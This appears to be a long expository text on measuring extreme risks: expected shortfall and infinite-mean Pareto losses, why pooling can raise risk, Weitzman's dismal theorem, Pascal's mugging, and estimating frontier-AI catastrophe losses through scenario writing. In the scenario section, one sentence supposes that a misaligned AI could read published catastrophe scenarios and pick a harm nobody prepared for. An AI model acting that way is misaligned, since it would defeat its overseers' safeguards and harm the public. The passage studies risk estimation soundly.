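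Frohwein, Haimes and Lambert (2000), in *Risk of Extreme Events in Multiobjective Decision Trees*, define the average for extreme events as the expected outcome in the worst 100(1 − α) per cent of cases, where α is a chosen probability rather than a tail exponent. For a continuous loss this is the same as ES. They were trying to solve the problem that an analyst can find the ordinary mean of a decision tree by averaging each branch and working backwards, but cannot find tail averages this way. For example, suppose a tree has two equally likely branches, one with no losses and the other with a 2 per cent chance of losing 100. Their 99 per cent ES values are 0 and 100, which average 50. But the chance of losing 100 in the whole tree is 1 per cent, so its ES is 100.

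The analyst also chooses the dividing lines, and the averages depend on the fitted distribution. *Risk Assessment of Extreme Events*, which applies the method to dam safety, calculates the expected damage given a flood of at least a stated return period, then examines how the result changes with the distribution assumed for annual flood peaks. For a heavy tail, the choice of distribution can determine whether f₄ is finite.

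### The same measures for heavy tails

For a Pareto distribution with a smallest loss of 1, both measures have simple formulas:

VaR_p = (1 − p)^(−1/α)

ES_p = α/(α − 1) × VaR_p if α > 1, and infinite if α ≤ 1

| Tail exponent α | Mean | 99% VaR | 99% ES | Chance of a loss above 1,000 | Mean with losses capped at 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.0 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 66 | 724 | 1 in 2,000 | 8.5 |
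| 0.8 | Infinite | 316 | Infinite | 1 in 250 | 75 |

When α = 2, the average loss beyond the VaR is twice the VaR. At α = 1.1 it is 11 times the VaR, and at α = 1.01 it is 101 times. ES therefore becomes extremely sensitive to α as α approaches 1, while VaR changes smoothly and stays finite on both sides of 1.

ES is infinite whenever the mean loss is infinite. At the 99 per cent level, ES is the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of cases, and the mean is a weighted average of ES and the average loss in the other 99 per cent. Losses in that 99 per cent can't exceed the VaR, so an infinite mean must come from the worst 1 per cent. Using a stricter level, such as 99.9 per cent, doesn't help. Chen and Wang point out that all convex risk measures, a broad family that includes ES, have the same problem with infinite-mean losses.

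A simulation can hide an infinite expected shortfall (ES), because any finite sample gives a finite estimate, which tends to keep growing as the analyst adds runs.

Capping the losses makes ES finite again, but its value then depends largely on the cap. For α = 0.8, raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million increases the 99 per cent ES from about 6,700 to 11,300, while the VaR stays at 316.

### When pooling makes things worse

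Insurance normally works because independent losses partly cancel out. If 100 companies share their losses equally, each one pays something close to the average instead of risking ruin. When the mean loss is infinite, sharing can leave each company worse off.

Economists have known of such cases for decades. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) cites a 1965 result by Fama for stable distributions, a family that includes some with infinite means. The problem became more pressing when regulators let banks model their own operational losses, such as fraud and system failures, because some of the estimated tail exponents were below 1. In *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (2006), Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin warned about the consequences for diversification and risk management generally. (The LDA, or loss distribution approach,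 is a banking version of the collective risk model.) A bank with several business lines whose tail exponents are below 1 can't assume that the sum of their VaRs is cautious.

Earlier results for general power laws apply in the limit of very high confidence levels. If n independent losses have the same exponent α, equal sharing multiplies each company's VaR by roughly n^(1/α − 1) at these levels. For ten companies, sharing cuts each company's VaR to about 0.3 times its original value if α = 2, but raises it to about 1.8 times if α = 0.8.

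Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that for Pareto losses with α ≤ 1, sharing raises VaR at every level, not only very high ones. For two losses with α = 1 and a minimum of 1, the reason is fairly simple. Suppose that two companies each pay half of the total. A company's share is at least x whenever either loss is at least 2x − 1, because the other loss is at least 1. The chance that this happens is

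2/(2x − 1) − 1/(2x − 1)²

which is greater than 1/x, the chance that a single loss is at least x, for every x above 1.

The effect is much stronger when α = 1/2. A company that keeps its own loss then has a 1 per cent chance of paying more than 10,000. If it shares equally with one other company, that chance rises to 1.41 per cent, and its 99 per cent VaR doubles to 20,000. Sharing means the company pays only half of its own loss but also half of the other company's, and with a tail this heavy, the extra frequency of large losses matters more than their smaller size.

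The theorem has four main assumptions:

- All the losses follow the same distribution.
- That distribution is a Pareto with α ≤ 1 or one of a class of related infinite-mean distributions, including the generalized Pareto with ξ ≥ 1.
- The losses are independent or "weakly negatively associated", which means that learning that one loss is small never makes it more likely that the others are small.
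- The shares are fixed and add up to 1.

The result also covers standard Pareto losses that happen only if a rare event, such as an earthquake, triggers them. But it can't hold for losses with a finite mean, unless all the losses are always equal. It also doesn't show that a risk-averse person who maximises expected utility should refuse to share, because sharing and not sharing both have an expected utility of minus infinity.

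Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that, for independent Pareto losses with α ≤ 1, spreading the shares more evenly always makes the total loss stochastically larger, and extended the result to some positively dependent losses. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2025) describes a version for independent Pareto losses with different distributions.

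Positive dependence between losses usually makes pooling less useful, but when the losses have infinite means, it can reduce the harm that pooling does. If all the losses were identical, pooling would change nothing, so each company would avoid the added risk that comes from pooling independent losses. Chen and Wang report that, for some kinds of dependence, the extreme tail of the total loss becomes thinner as the dependence strengthens.

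They also model a market in which companies can trade such losses. In equilibrium, the companies may swap entire risks but never share them. If the losses instead have finite means and the companies use ES, they share all the risks in proportion to what each started with.

The theorem does not strictly apply to bounded losses, and arguably all real losses are bounded. But *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* shows that, at any given VaR level, sharing still raises VaR if the cap on losses is high enough. In the two-company example with α = 1/2, any cap above 40,000 leaves the VaR figures unchanged. *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk* (2019) derives a similar reversal but concedes that such catastrophic models may not be relevant in practice.

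With a cap of 1 million, sharing still doubles each company's 99 per cent VaR, from 10,000 to 20,000, but lowers the ES from 190,000 to about 180,000. Sharing makes losses of 20,000 more common and losses near 1 million rarer. Whether it is safer depends on which losses matter to the company, which neither measure can determine. A company that would go bankrupt at 15,000 is safer keeping its own risk, whereas one that could survive a loss of 500,000 but not 1 million is safer sharing.

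Sharing risk changes who pays for an earthquake but not the total damage. The theorem is therefore a warning to insurers, and it doesn't justify preferring one large hazard to several small ones.

### Errors in small samples

VaR exists for every distribution, but it can be hard to estimate. The usual estimate of the 99 per cent VaR is the second largest loss when 100 losses are on record, and the eleventh largest when there are 1,000. The table shows the range that contains the middle 90 per cent of such estimates for the Pareto distributions above.

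| Tail exponent α | True 99% VaR | Range from 100 losses | Range from 1,000 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 4.6–17 | 7.7–13 |
| 1.1 | 66 | 16–170 | 41–100 |
| 0.8 | 316 | 46–1,150 | 160–580 |

For α = 0.8, two analysts with separate records of 100 losses could easily produce estimates that differ by a factor of 10. If the losses are yearly totals, each record takes a century to collect.

ES is even harder to estimate. In a record of 100 losses, the worst 1 per cent is a single loss, so the simple estimate of ES is the largest loss in the record. For α = 1.1 the true ES is 724, but the median estimate is 92, and about 93 per cent of such records give an estimate that is too low.

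Fitting a Pareto distribution uses all the data and usually does better. But suppose 100 losses give an estimate of α = 1.1, with a standard error of 0.11. The 95 per cent interval for α runs from 0.88 to 1.32. The corresponding 99 per cent VaR is between 33 and 183, which is wide but usable, while the ES is anywhere from 138 to infinity, so 100 losses are too few to establish whether it is finite. Most of the fits to nuclear accidents, wars and epidemics had fewer than 100 losses above the threshold.

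### Which measures remain usable

When α is clearly above 1, as for many ordinary insurance losses, ES is better than VaR because it accounts for the size of the worst losses. When the interval for α includes 1, an ES figure mostly reflects the cap or the fitted formula. Three simpler measures remain meaningful in that case.

Quantiles such as VaR are always finite, and raising a cap that is already above the quantile doesn't affect them. But they don't measure the size of losses beyond the chosen level, so an analyst should report several, for instance at 90, 99 and 99.9 per cent. Chen and Wang also mention range value at risk, which averages VaR between two levels. For α = 0.8, the average between 99 and 99.9 per cent is about 1,100. This average contains more information than a single quantile, but it leaves out the worst one in 1,000 cases, which make the mean infinite.

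The curve that gives the VaR for a chosen probability also gives the probability of exceeding a chosen loss. For catastrophes, this probability is often more useful than VaR, because the size of loss that matters usually depends on something outside the distribution, such as the number of hospital beds or an insurer's capital. A list of probabilities for 1,000, 1 million and 100 million deaths is also harder to manipulate than a single VaR. The owner of the two chemical plants could keep a $1 billion accident out of the VaR by holding its probability just below 1 per cent, but the accident would still count towards the probability of a $1 billion loss. However, the probabilities of losses larger than any on record are still extrapolations.

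A mean with a stated cap is also useful, because analysts can add it up across hazards like any other expected loss. The Pareto table gives capped means of 2.0, 8.5 and 75, which clearly separate the three tails. But raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million increases the last figure from 75 to 122, so a capped mean is of little use to a reader who doesn't know the cap. Because a low cap could make a dangerous activity look safe, the analyst should also give the probability of a loss above the cap, which is about one in 63,000 for the third tail with a cap of 1 million.

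## Deciding when expected harm is infinite or rests on tiny probabilities

Setting a cap on losses makes the expected loss finite, but a government still has to decide how much to spend when that estimate depends almost entirely on the cap, or on an event with a one-in-a-billion chance. Economists have argued about this problem since 2009, mostly in relation to climate change, and mathematicians and philosophers have argued about gambles with the same structure since 1713.

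### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much consumption a society should give up now to secure one extra unit for people living about two centuries later. The answer depends on how poor those people might be, because an extra unit matters more to the poor. Let c be future consumption as a fraction of today's. Economists commonly assume that the benefit of an extra unit, the marginal utility, is c^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, people who have lost 90 per cent of their consumption value an extra unit 100 times as much as we do. The society should then give up

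β × E[c^(−η)]

units now, where β is the discount on future benefits.

Let z be the logarithmic loss, −ln c, so that a 90 per cent fall in consumption gives a z of 2.3 and a 99 per cent fall gives 4.6. Marginal utility becomes e^(ηz), and

E[c^(−η)] = ∫ e^(ηz) f(z) dz

where f is the probability density of z. If f falls only as a power of z, the exponential eventually grows faster than f shrinks, and the integral is infinite. An ordinary expected loss is infinite only when the tail exponent is 1 or less. This expectation is infinite for every exponent, even 100.

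The table compares two invented distributions that both give a 1 per cent chance of losing at least 90 per cent of consumption. In one, z has a power-law tail with an exponent of 4. In the other, z follows a normal distribution (a bell curve).

| Fall in consumption | Marginal utility (η = 2) | Chance, power law | Chance × utility | Chance, normal | Chance × utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
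| 99% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,600 | 6.3 | 1 in 610,000 | 0.016 |
| 99.9% | 1 million | 1 in 8,100 | 123 | 1 in 670 billion | 0.0000015 |
| 99.99% | 100 million | 1 in 25,600 | 3,900 | 1 in 10²⁰ | Below 10⁻¹² |

Weitzman also argued that a power-law tail is almost unavoidable. Suppose log consumption follows a normal distribution, but scientists have to estimate its spread, s, from n observations. He gave s a prior proportional to s^(−k), which doesn't depend on the units of measurement. Averaging over the values of s that remain possible then gives a density that falls only as z^(−(n+k)). The observations make very large values of s unlikely, but the probability of those values falls only as a power of s, so the density of z also falls only as a power of z. More data makes the tail thinner, but it remains a power law.

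To get a finite answer, he set a floor D on consumption, below which the society in effect dies, and tied it to the value of a statistical life. This is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their own risk of death. If that value is V times yearly consumption, then with η = 2

D = 1 / (1 + V)

Studies of individuals suggest a V of about 100, which puts the floor at 1 per cent of today's consumption. Weitzman thought that the value of civilisation, or of life on Earth, was presumably much higher. A V of 1,000 puts the floor at 0.1 per cent. In the power-law example above, falls of more than 90 per cent contribute about 12 to the expected marginal utility with the 1 per cent floor and about 185 with the 0.1 per cent floor. The "dismal theorem" is the result that expected marginal utility grows without limit as V does.

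He illustrated this with a catastrophe that would end all life and has a probability q of 0.5 per cent. With his utility function and η = 2, the society should be willing to pay until 1 / (1 + qV) of its consumption remains. For V = 1,000, one-sixth remains, so it should be willing to pay 83 per cent of its consumption. For V = 100, it should be willing to pay 33 per cent.

### What the economists replied

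In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepted that the choice of distribution matters but thought that the theorem's conditions hold only in limited cases. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) concentrated on the utility function. A society that regards zero consumption as infinitely bad would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a hit were 10^(−1,000,000). No society does or should behave this way, so he would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

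Even with the standard utility function, the result depends on which quantity has the power-law tail. If it is 1/c rather than the logarithm of c, the expectation is finite whenever the tail exponent is greater than η. Nordhaus looked at ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of more than 15 per cent, he estimated an exponent of 4.2, which is well above the usual values of η. For falls of more than 70 per cent, the estimate was only 2.4 ± 0.75, which is too uncertain to show whether the expectation is finite when η = 2. A country's collapse is also weak evidence about a global one, because a ruined country can still trade with its neighbours and get help from them.

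Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, kept the heavy tail and capped marginal utility instead. He compared a Pareto distribution for warming with a thin-tailed exponential one, choosing them so that both give about a 10 per cent chance of at least 4.5°C. In his model, consumption is 1/(1 + T) after T degrees of warming, and marginal utility stops rising at some temperature. His formulas give these values for η = 2:

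| Warming at which marginal utility stops rising | Expected marginal utility, thin tail | Expected marginal utility, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 100°C | 13.0 | 63 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a low cap, the thin tail justifies more spending because it gives a higher chance of moderate warming (36 per cent for at least 2°C, against 23 per cent with the heavy tail). Pindyck concluded that whether a tail is fat or thin is not decisive by itself. But his model also supports Weitzman's earlier reply to critics who would remove the infinity with a cap, which was that the resulting number depends on a cap nobody knows how to choose. The thin-tailed column barely changes after 10°C, while the heavy-tailed one keeps rising. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared far more about these basic ideas than about the theorem's particular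 form.

Another reply, from Horowitz and Lange (2014) in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, shows that a society should spend only a finite amount on protection even when the marginal benefit of the first unit is infinite. Suppose that future consumption will equal today's, except for a one-in-a-million chance that it will be zero. With η = 2 and no discounting, the first unit saved for the future is infinitely valuable. But once the society saves something, future consumption can no longer be zero, and the value of saving more falls quickly. The best amount to save is about 0.6 per cent of today's consumption.

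Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, found this reply unconvincing because it assumes that savings are certain to survive the catastrophe. Cutting emissions only changes the odds. Suppose that the density of warming falls as T^(−g) and that consumption falls as T^(−γ) at high temperatures. Expected utility is then finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

A standard climate model uses γ = 2, and one theory of climate feedbacks gives g = 2, so η has to be below 1.5. Weitzman's steeper damage function lowers the limit to about 1.15. If no policy makes the tail thin enough, every policy short of spending everything has an expected utility of minus infinity. Physical limits on warming might not help, because consumption could reach zero at a finite temperature.

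However, Millner accepted the objection to the utility function. He suggested adding a small constant, ν, to a rescaled c, which keeps marginal utility finite at zero. In his example, lowering ν from 1 to 0.001 multiplies the value of a sure unit in the future by about 10⁸, but the exact value of ν hardly matters above 1. Choosing ν means judging how bad a catastrophe is, and simply averaging individual preferences can't settle that. Millner shows that if people differ enough in risk aversion, the most cautious few can make society's total utility infinitely negative even when no individual's is.

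The size of the danger also matters less for a decision than what a policy can do about it. Nordhaus points out that if no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, they would be irrelevant to the choice between policies, however much they added to the expected loss. Spending on one catastrophe also leaves less for the others. Pindyck imagines twelve catastrophes, each of which would justify spending 10 per cent of GDP if it were the only one. Together they would require 120 per cent of GDP, which is impossible, so the amount for each has to fall.

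The replies show that the infinity comes mostly from a utility function that nobody would defend at zero consumption. The tail still matters, because reasonable choices of floor and cap give answers that differ severalfold.

### From St. Petersburg to Pascal's mugging

The oldest problem of this kind is the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected payout (½ × $2, then ¼ × $4), so the total is infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay even $100 to play.

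The game's payouts have a tail exponent of 1, the borderline case, so a cap greatly lowers its expected value. If the casino can't pay more than $100 trillion, roughly a year's world output, the game is worth about $47. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed that money matters less the more one has, and he measured its usefulness by its logarithm. This resolves the paradox for the original game but not for a version with faster-growing prizes. As Millner notes, Karl Menger proved in 1934 that some version of the paradox exists for any utility function without an upper bound.

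Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described a finite version in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life in return. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his promise. The expected gain is 100 happy days, which Pascal values more than his wallet, so he hands it over.

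Pascal could reply that he believes larger promises less. This works if his probability falls faster than the promise grows, because the product of the two then shrinks. That requires a tail exponent above 1, the same condition as for a finite mean. The economist Robin Hanson gave a reason to expect a similar pattern when the stakes are other people's lives. Few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others, so anyone who seems to be in one should suspect a mistake. But it is hard to show that every belief should follow such a rule, and a single exception would be enough to justify handing over the wallet.

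### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that any principle for refusing the mugger while otherwise following expected value has a drawback. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, which seems a good trade. He then keeps offering swaps, each time multiplying the number of years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is about 2 in 10²².

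Someone who approves of every swap and of the final result is "reckless", because she gives up a sure benefit for an almost impossible one. If she refuses at some point, she is "timid", because she turns down a reward ten times as large to avoid a 0.1 per cent reduction in her chances. To stop the sequence for good, she must refuse however large the reward becomes. She could also say that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is worse than the first. She would then give up transitivity, the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A trader could charge her a small fee for each swap and lead her back to the ticket she started with.

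The same sequence works for losses. Replacing one certain death with a 99.9 per cent chance of ten deaths makes things worse, and so does each later step. A reckless government would therefore accept one certain death to avoid a 2-in-10²² chance of an astronomically large disaster.

For a public body that has to rank many projects, giving up transitivity is the hardest of these options to defend. Most proposed solutions are forms of timidity.

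### Bounded utility

A bound on utility keeps the expected value of every gamble finite, which solves both the St. Petersburg paradox and Pascal's mugging. It solves them by making the decision-maker timid, that is, unwilling to take some small risks however large the possible gain. If a million happy years is already 99.95 per cent as good as anything could be, a longer life of any length cannot justify a 0.1 per cent reduction in the chance of getting those million years.

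For catastrophes, the bound limits how bad a loss can be, and the estimator has to choose where to set it. Suppose the badness of D deaths is 1 − e^(−D/K). If K is 1 billion, the deaths of 4 billion people have a badness of 0.982 and the deaths of all 8 billion have a badness of 0.9997. A government using this scale would prefer a 98 per cent chance that everyone dies to the certainty that half of humanity dies. Raising K to 1 trillion avoids this absurd result, because badness is then almost proportional to the number of deaths up to the present population. The bound then has almost no effect on ordinary estimates of expected deaths and matters only for estimates that count future people. An extinction that prevented 10¹⁶ future lives would be about 125 times as bad as the deaths of 8 billion people, whereas without the bound it would be more than a million times as bad.

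Hayden Wilkinson objects in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) that such theories make present choices depend on irrelevant facts. If the bound applies to all the value in history, whether to take a gamble today could depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt. The analyst could instead apply the bound only to the consequences of each decision, but her ranking of the options would then depend on whether she treated ten safety measures as one decision or ten.

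Millner uses a theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky (2000) to argue that bounded utility makes policy choices independent of catastrophes with very low probability. The theorem implies that if one policy is better than another, changing what happens in sufficiently unlikely events won't reverse the ranking. How unlikely the events must be depends on the bound. If the worst outcome is 100 million units of utility below the best and the policies differ by 0.01 units, the theorem only guarantees that events with a chance below about one in 20 billion can't reverse the ranking, so a one-in-a-billion catastrophe still could.

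### Ignoring very small probabilities

Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, prefers to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. He argues that people live only once, and that maximising expected utility could lead them to spend everything they have on gambles that will almost certainly fail. Nicolaus Bernoulli had suggested the same idea for the St. Petersburg game. In the eighteenth century, Buffon set the threshold at one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Monton sets it at about one in 2 quadrillion.

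The choice of threshold matters little in the St. Petersburg game, which is worth $13 if we ignore outcomes less likely than Buffon's threshold (1 in 10,000) and $50 if we use Monton's (1 in 2 quadrillion). It matters far more for a hazard with a heavier tail. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 0.7, ignoring the worst 1 in 10,000 losses gives an expected loss of about 120 times the smallest loss, while ignoring only the worst 1 in 2 quadrillion gives about 8 million times the smallest loss. The threshold therefore works like a cap on losses, and the analyst has as little evidence for choosing it as for choosing a cap.

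Like Beninson and Lindell's ratio, a probability threshold gives results that depend on how finely the analyst divides up an accident. If the threshold is one in a million, a one-in-100,000 accident counts, but if the analyst splits it into a thousand equally likely variants, none of them counts. She can avoid this by applying the threshold to the exceedance curve and ignoring only losses that have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being reached or exceeded.

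This remedy doesn't work across separate decisions. If 1,000 laboratories each have a one-in-2-million chance per year of starting a pandemic, each can ignore the risk, even though together they would start a pandemic about every 2,000 years. A regulator therefore has to set the threshold for the whole activity, and perhaps for all activities over many years. The threshold for any single project may then be so low that it excludes very little. Monton's threshold is low enough to avoid most of these problems, but it is also too low to exclude the one-in-a-billion risks that governments argue about.

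### Accepting the conclusion

Wilkinson accepts what he calls fanaticism, the view that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough that a chance of winning it at that probability is better than the sure benefit. His argument, which resembles the devil's swaps, is that anyone who denies fanaticism must either at some point let a tiny change in probability outweigh any increase in the prize, or judge small and large stakes by different rules.

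He adds an argument about learning. Suppose you are uncertain how much value there has been elsewhere in the universe or in the distant past. Some theories that reject fanaticism could require you to prefer the safe option until you investigated, even if you knew you would prefer the gamble whatever you found. It would be odd to have to investigate before choosing the gamble when you already know that every possible finding would support it.

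These objections to the alternatives are serious, but they give little help to someone who has to choose. An estimate of 10⁻²⁰ can't come from any record, and the chance that the underlying argument is wrong is far larger than the estimate. The mugger might equally well reward people who refuse him. Without evidence either way, the two possibilities roughly cancel, but nobody can show that they cancel exactly. If the stakes are large enough, even a slight imbalance would decide the matter.

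Accepting fanaticism also makes infinite stakes hard to exclude. If a finite prize can outweigh a tiny probability, it is natural to think an infinite prize can too. But if every option has some chance of an infinite result, every option's expected value is infinite or undefined. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) discuss the related problem that, if the future contains infinite value, many theories on which we should care about its vast size seem to imply that no available action is better than any other.

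A limited version of the view is easier to accept. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and governments routinely spend money to reduce risks of that size to individuals. Seat belts reduce the chance of death on a single journey by far less than one in a million. Objections to relying on tiny probabilities are much stronger at one in 10²⁰ than at one in a million, where frequencies and physical models can still provide some evidence.

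### Precaution and worst cases

Some critics would drop expected values when probabilities are unknown. The strongest form of the precautionary principle forbids any activity until its promoters show that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this principle is paralysing because every option carries risks. Banning nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal, which also kills people, so the principle would forbid both the reactors and the ban.

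In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein supports giving special attention to catastrophic and irreversible harm. In some cases he would use the maximin rule, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule makes most sense when nobody can assign probabilities, the worst outcome is far worse than the alternatives, and avoiding it requires little sacrifice. Without such limits, following the rule would mean giving up almost anything to remove a conceivable disaster. The rule also fails to rank two options if extinction is possible under both.

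Chichilnisky proposed a compromise. She objected that expected utility ignores rare events when utility is bounded, and she wanted a rule that responds to both rare and common ones. Her rule adds a term that depends on the extremes to the ordinary expectation. A simple version would score each policy by

(1 − w) × expected loss + w × worst possible loss

with a small weight w. Suppose that one measure prevents 1,000 deaths every year and another removes a one-in-a-trillion yearly chance of killing 8 billion people. The second prevents only 0.008 expected deaths a year. But with w at one in a million, it also reduces the extra term by 8,000, so it wins easily. The result would be the same if the chance were one in 10³⁰. This version is therefore highly sensitive to which disasters the analyst considers possible, and it needs an estimate of the maximum loss, which is usually the least certain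 number of all.

Precautionary rules are more useful for deciding what evidence to demand. Before allowing an activity that might cause an irreversible catastrophe, a regulator can ask for independent checks, small trials and a way to stop the activity. These measures don't require a precise probability, and an expected-loss calculation often supports them too, because the loss from waiting for information is small compared with the loss from a mistake that nobody can undo.

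### Jones's calculation for AI

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, avoids both infinite stakes and tiny probabilities in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He counts only the lives of people alive now, using the value Americans put on reducing their own risk of death. American agencies set the value of a statistical life at around $10 million, which is 116 times GDP per person (about $86,000). This ratio is close to Weitzman's V for individuals.

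If advanced AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and each life is valued at $10 million, removing that risk is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, or nearly 6 per cent of GDP a year if spread over 20 years. Simple multiplication somewhat overstates the value, because the more people pay, the more they value their remaining money. With V = 116, Weitzman's formula gives 54 per cent of one year's consumption, while simple multiplication gives 116 per cent. Jones compares the figures with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

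A large willingness to pay doesn't show that the money would achieve anything, so Jones also uses a fuller model in which spending reduces the risk with diminishing returns. He concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year can be justified, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, 1 per cent is roughly $300 billion.

Spending 1 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about $8,600 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending breaks even when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.086 percentage points. That is about a twelfth of a 1 per cent risk, or 86 per cent of a 0.1 per cent risk. The case for spending therefore doesn't depend on astronomical numbers of future people, but on how much risk the money would remove, which nobody has measured.

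## Estimating the harm from frontier AI without a record of large losses

Estimating the expected loss from frontier AI requires a frequency and a severity, but there is no record of large losses from which to estimate either. Some analysts write scenarios and ask specialists to estimate the losses from each. Others model the steps that lead to harm, or ask experts how likely a catastrophe is. Near misses and tests of AI models add some evidence about frequency, but almost none about how bad the worst outcomes could be.

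### Pricing imagined disasters

American insurers already price disasters that have never happened. Under a federal terrorism insurance programme, they have to estimate what they would lose in hypothetical attacks. In one of these, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a similar exercise for AI, repeated in rounds:

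1. An agency, which could be a government body, a non-profit or an insurer, writes one detailed scenario of an AI catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely the scenario is and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real events and update their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into a new total.
5. It publishes the scenario and the revised estimates.
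6. It writes another scenario and starts again.

A scenario describes a sequence of events, who or what acts at each stage, and the circumstances. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 people to it on the New York subway. The most useful scenarios include a point where someone could have prevented the disaster, for instance by noticing the terrorist's requests to the model.

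Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined, and those known to God alone. If λ is the frequency of a kind of catastrophe and ξ is its mean loss, the estimate is

expected loss = sum of λξ over observed kinds + sum of λξ over imagined kinds

Suppose the underwriters think that one imagined disaster would happen once in 10 years and kill 100 people, and that another would happen once in 10,000 years and kill a million. The first adds 10 expected deaths a year and the second adds 100, for a total of 110.

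The analyst has to multiply each scenario's frequency by its severity before adding the results. Within a category such as cyberattacks, the paper instead multiplies one frequency by one mean severity. That works for observed events, because the common kinds appear more often in the average, but each imagined scenario appears only once, however rare it is. The simple average of the two death tolls above is 500,050, and multiplying it by the combined frequency gives about 50,000 deaths a year instead of 110. The paper's formulas also add up the rounds within a category in one place and divide by the number of rounds in another. If ten scenarios describe different attacks, their expected losses should be added.

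The losses from a specific scenario are easier to estimate, but its frequency is harder to assign. The chance of a bomb on that corner of Atlanta at that hour is practically zero, so the underwriters have to decide what wider class of attacks the scenario represents. The classes must not overlap, or the total will count some attacks twice. Insurers avoid this difficulty in the terrorism exercise because they report only their losses. The exercise is therefore a good precedent for estimating severity but provides none for frequency.

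The case for writing scenarios is that an analyst who writes none will miss most of the imagined risks. If she notices a share π of them, her estimate is too low by (1 − π)λξ. With π at 0.3 and λξ, the true expected loss, at 100 deaths a year, she would estimate 30. But this comparison assumes that the underwriters are right on average. If they estimated 200, her estimate would be closer to the truth than theirs. Carpenter and colleagues claim that even biased scenario writing is better than none as long as it produces new scenarios, but that is true only if the underwriters don't overestimate the risk too badly. The researchers recognise this danger and keep the writers and underwriters apart so that a frightening story doesn't automatically get a high probability.

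The total leaves out the catastrophes nobody has imagined. This omission affects the expected loss, though Carpenter and colleagues say it doesn't affect their comparison, since neither analyst can foresee those catastrophes. They also warn that an analyst with a long list of scenarios may become overconfident. Kaplan and Garrick's extra row for unlisted accidents would make the omission visible, though someone would still have to guess the damage.

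AI could also make the class of unimagined harms more dangerous. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might read the published scenarios and choose a harm nobody had prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private. That would reduce the benefit of the fifth step, which is to let other researchers and insurers learn from each scenario.

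### The tails that the model rules out

Carpenter and colleagues assume that the loss X has a finite mean and a moment-generating function,

M(s) = E[e^(sX)]

Its derivatives at s = 0 give the mean, the mean square and so on. For this to work in the usual way, M(s) must be finite for some s above zero. By Markov's inequality,

P(X > x) ≤ M(s) × e^(−sx)

so the chance of exceeding x has to fall at least exponentially. A power-law tail falls more slowly than that, even with a tail exponent of 100. So does the tail of a lognormal distribution, although its mean, variance and higher moments are all finite. The assumption therefore excludes both of the distributions that researchers have fitted to epidemics.

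This conflicts with the paper's claim that the framework can handle distributions "with massive extrema". The broader family of random processes it uses can include heavy-tailed losses, but the extra assumption excludes them. That assumption is stronger than the main results need, since the formula for the expected loss requires only a finite mean and the formula for the variance requires a finite mean square. Weakening it would make the method more general, but would not help with α below 1, where most of the estimates for wars, epidemics and nuclear accidents lie.

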